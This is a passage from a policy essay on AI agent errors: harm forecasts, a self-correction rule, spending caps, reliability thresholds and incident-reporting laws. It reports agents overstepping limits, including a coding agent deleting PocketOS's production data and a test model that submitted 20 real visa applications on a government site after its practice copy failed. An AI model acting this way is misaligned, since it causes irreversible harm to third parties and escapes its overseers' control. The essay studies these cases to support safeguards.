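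In two years p falls to an eighth of its starting value for all three agents, so yearly harm falls only if the other factors together grow less than eightfold. For the coding assistant they grow fourfold, which halves the harm, because automatic tests keep c steady and a mistake still wastes half an hour of work. For the refund agent they grow sixfold, mostly because staff stop checking carefully, and harm falls by 25%. It would fall by 81% if staff went on catching 90% of errors. For the personal agent they grow 13.5-fold, mostly because N grows ninefold, so total harm rises by 69% even though each action becomes more than five times safer.

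The speed at which p falls is the most uncertain of these assumptions, and it changes every verdict:

| Failures halve every | Coding assistant | Refund agent | Personal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | harm falls 94% | falls 91% | falls 79% |
| 8 months | falls 50% | falls 25% | rises 69% |
| 14 months | rises 22% | rises 83% | rises to four times its level |
| Slowest pace that keeps harm level | 12 months | 9.3 months | 6.4 months |

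A mistake about the starting value of L changes the estimated amount of harm but not its trend. If the lost house payments were ten times as common, the personal agent would already cause $5.1 million of harm a year, but the larger L would multiply the harm in both years equally. A company that is unsure of L can therefore still judge whether the harm is rising or falling, but not whether it is small enough to ignore.

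### A rule based on who would notice

No forecast in the table holds across the whole range, including the one for the coding assistant. But a wrong forecast has much worse consequences for some agents than for others. If the coding assistant's errors cost 22% more after two years, the company will see programmers redoing work, pay for it, and be able to change the assistant's settings the same week. If wrongful refusals cost customers 83% more, the retailer might notice only that it spent less on refunds that month.

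Self-correction is therefore most plausible where failures are frequent, visible and reversible, and the buyer bears the harm. It is least plausible where any of these conditions is missing.

These properties don't all carry the same weight. A company can't respond to a loss it doesn't see, and has little reason to respond to one it doesn't pay for, so visibility and payment are both necessary. Frequency and reversibility can partly replace each other. A rare error that somebody can undo does little damage, and a common error that nobody can undo at least teaches the buyer quickly. A usable version of the rule is:

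**rely on self-correction if the buyer would notice the error and pay for most of it, and the error is either common or reversible**

The rule applies to each kind of error separately, not to an agent as a whole. When the refund agent pays too much, the retailer loses the money and can find the mistake in its accounts, so it will probably correct the error. When the same agent refuses a valid claim, the customer loses the money, so the retailer probably won't correct the error. The personal agent's lost house payment doesn't meet the rule's conditions either, because it is rare and hard to reverse, even though the user would notice it at once.

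A coding agent that can reach live data is a mixed case, and the PocketOS deletion is one example. PocketOS noticed the loss and bore part of it, while the car-rental firms bore the rest. The deletion was a rare event, and customers couldn't undo it themselves. Someone applying the rule would not have relied on self-correction, and would have expected a fix only after somebody had been harmed. Railway added an undo period for such deletions only after this one.

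Since the repair, deleting a volume at Railway can be undone, so a customer who would bear most of the loss can now reasonably rely on the market to correct that kind of error. Overwriting records inside a volume or publishing a customer list still fails the test. One case is weak support for the rule, especially when that case helped to suggest it.

### Limits on irreversible actions

Where the rule gives a bad result, a company or lawmaker can often change the error's properties instead of waiting for a better model. Spending caps, narrow access keys and undo periods do this. A company can test them by having the agent try to exceed a limit on a dummy account.

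In the table, a $10,000 cap on any single payment would reduce the personal agent's average loss from $100 to $41, cutting its present yearly harm by 59% without any improvement in the model. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* similarly points out that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, however capable it is. For example, a seller could offer a very capable shopping agent that must wait a day before making a large transfer.

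Limits make an agent less convenient, so a seller who adds them may lose customers to one who doesn't. Limits are also weaker outside the systems a company controls. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August 2026, though the department processed none of them. An undo period on Anthropic's own computers would not have withdrawn the applications. Blocking the website would have prevented them, but a personal agent is useful because it can act on other people's sites.

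### Reliability thresholds before unattended use

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum scores for consistency and safety before they move an agent from a trial to real work, much as aircraft systems need certification. They also suggest setting higher minimums for agents with more autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable when it works unsupervised.

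The earlier test for staff who stop checking entirely can also set such a threshold, because no one reviews an unattended agent's work. The refund agent now errs on 0.5% of claims and its staff catch 90% of the errors, which leaves uncaught errors on 0.05% of claims. To do no more harm per claim unattended, the agent would have to err on at most 0.05% of claims. Its forecast error rate in two years is 0.0625%, which is an eightfold improvement but still slightly above the threshold.

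By the rule of three, the retailer would need 6,000 test claims without an error to show with 95% confidence that the agent meets the threshold. It receives that many claims in about three weeks, but people would have to determine the right answer to each. An agent that only just met the threshold would almost always fail this test, and one with a tenth of that error rate would pass about three times in four. A larger test that allowed a few errors would fail fewer agents that meet the threshold, but it would cost more.

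Thresholds are therefore practical for common errors in a narrow job. They can't rule out the personal agent's house-payment error, which occurs about once in every 12.5 million actions. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that developers could train for the scores without fixing the underlying faults, and that companies could use a good score to justify releasing an agent too early. They consider passing the tests necessary but not sufficient, and recommend repeating them because databases, tools and customers' requests change.

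### Requiring human approval

Anthropic argues that it is too early for legislators to mandate particular forms of oversight, such as requiring a person to approve what an agent does. It says that requiring approval for every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", since experienced users often monitor the work instead of approving each step. It would prefer rules that focus on whether people are in a position to monitor the agent effectively and intervene.

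Anthropic sells agents and would face some of that friction, but its argument is sound for approval prompts, since testers in its later study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. The alternative standard needs to be more specific, though, because nobody could have intervened in time at PocketOS. For irreversible actions, a rule could require a delay long enough for someone to step in, and let the company decide whether a person, a second model or both should watch. The company could then test its arrangement by planting errors.

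### Which accidents companies have to report

Buyers and lawmakers could learn from reports about errors that victims can't trace and sellers don't advertise. But few of the reporting duties in force in December 2026 cover ordinary agent accidents.

| Law | Who must report | In force? | Does it cover a deleted database or a wrongful refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Yes | Not ordinarily |
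| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 | Developers of the largest models | From the start of 2027 | Not ordinarily |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Yes | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | In practice from December 2027 or August 2028 | Only in high-risk uses, and only if the harm is serious |
| US securities rules | Companies with publicly traded shares | Yes | Only a cybersecurity incident that matters to investors |
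| US state data-breach laws | Companies that expose certain personal information | Yes | Only if such information leaks |

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "critical safety incident" must involve death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, so a buyer comparing agents would see only a yearly anonymous summary.

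The threshold is high enough to exclude even the attack on Hugging Face, according to California officials cited in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. New York and Illinois will shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). No federal law fills the gap. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that a company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour it finds in testing if no data leaked and no investor or consumer was harmed. The White House's AI task force has told developers to disclose incidents immediately, Hoefer reports, but in October officials were still designing the process, and the accompanying federal guidance is voluntary.

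European law is broader as written. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but lawyers disagree about what counts as serious. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably excludes the attack, because nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. OpenAI reported the attack, but the EU's AI Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the company filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems.

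Article 73 would reach more companies because it covers high-risk systems rather than large models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that the obligations for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for products that other EU safety laws already cover, though an online text of *Article 73* still gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. If Orrick's dates are right, the reporting duty probably has little to apply to before then. The law firm Freshfields says that the Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. That could cover an agent that discriminates between job applicants, but probably not one that refuses refunds.

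### What better reporting would need

GovAI recommends that mandatory reports include near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends requiring independent investigations of serious cases, making developers keep the necessary records, and testing legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Near misses matter most for rare losses. Another Railway customer lost a volume before PocketOS did, and that loss could have served as a warning to every company with a similar delete command.

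These proposals still concentrate on the largest developers. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue for independent reporting that also covers agents built on smaller and openly available models. This suits agent accidents better, because the company that sets an agent's permissions often contributes as much to an accident as the company that trained the model. However, covering every such company would be expensive, and many trivial reports could make the serious ones hard to find. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, discusses mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. A lawmaker could combine them by requiring reports of irreversible harm to outsiders and inviting reports of everything else.

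Reporting accidents can't prevent the first one. Buyers need to know how many actions an agent took as well as how many accidents it had. Waymo's record is good evidence that these two counts together show which products are safer, but weaker evidence that reporting alone makes products safer.

### A duty to show that an agent is safe enough

A stricter law would make the developer produce evidence of safety before or during use, instead of making victims prove carelessness afterwards. Merken and Scarcella describe a Senate proposal that would let the commerce secretary seek evidence that AI companies are taking precautions, under a "duty of care". Such a law is attractive because the developer has the logs, the test results and the money to run more tests, all of which strangers harmed by a personal agent lack.

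A developer can show that an agent has no means of paying out more than $500, or that its refund errors stay below 0.05% on a fair sample of claims, but it can't show by testing that a general-purpose agent will cause a catastrophe less than once in ten billion tasks. A duty to prove that would either ban the agent or reward the developer for confident assurances it can't support. A duty to prove only what others can check would be more useful, and would give developers a reason to build limits whose effect they can prove.

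The EU has already had this problem. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that nobody knew exactly what proof of compliance would be enough for high-risk systems, because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The EU then postponed the main deadline by 16 months.

### The risk of acting too early

Critics of early regulation fear that it will entrench poor practice or delay safer products. For example, if a law in 2025 had required human approval of every agent action, Anthropic could not have replaced its permission prompts with the automated check that caught many more dangerous commands in the company's test.

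Delay can also do harm. If a refund agent makes fewer mistakes than the clerks it would replace, every month of waiting costs customers money. Rules can also discourage improvements to products already on sale. Orrick notes that the EU's requirements will apply to most high-risk systems sold before the deadline only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, which gives providers a reason to leave old systems alone.

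The objection is strongest against rules that prescribe a method, and much weaker against a rule that limits the damage or requires a report. A cap on unreviewed transfers doesn't favour any particular model or form of supervision, and a legislature can raise it as evidence accumulates. Waiting also allows harm that tends to be missing from the objection. In the eight-month scenario, the personal agent causes another $550,000 of harm a year by the end of the second year, and much of it falls on people who get nothing from the agent's work.

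The company can rely on self-correction for the coding assistant as long as the test environment stays closed. The retailer should keep its reviewers until the refund agent passes the 0.05% test, and afterwards have someone recheck a sample of refusals, since customers bear the harm from wrong ones. The personal agent needs payment caps and delays first, because they can be shown to work now, without a forecast. A duty to report harm done to outsiders would then help find the errors that caps don't prevent.

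### Signs that a judgement was wrong

Since every one of these verdicts depends on uncertain trends, whoever makes one should decide in advance what would change it. Several signs would suggest that self-correction is not working:

- **Accidents per completed task rise.** Growing use alone would not explain this, so errors or missed errors must have become more common.
- **Outsiders find most of the serious errors.** If customers report 20 wrongful refusals and the retailer's staff had already found only five of them, staff are probably catching about a quarter of such errors, not 90%. The estimate assumes that the errors customers complain about are typical.
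- **Exposure outgrows reliability.** For the coding assistant, harm rises if N doubles every year while failures take longer than 12 months to halve.
- **Staff miss more planted errors** after a new model arrives.
- **A loss exceeds the supposed maximum.** One such loss shows that the agent had permissions nobody had counted, even if insurance paid for it.
- **Near-miss reports stop while use grows.** The agent may have improved, but people may also have stopped looking or reporting.

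A company can also be too cautious. Suppose an agent under close review keeps its failure rate below the threshold for a year, and staff still catch most of the errors planted to test them. The low rate is then probably real, and the company can relax its review of reversible actions.
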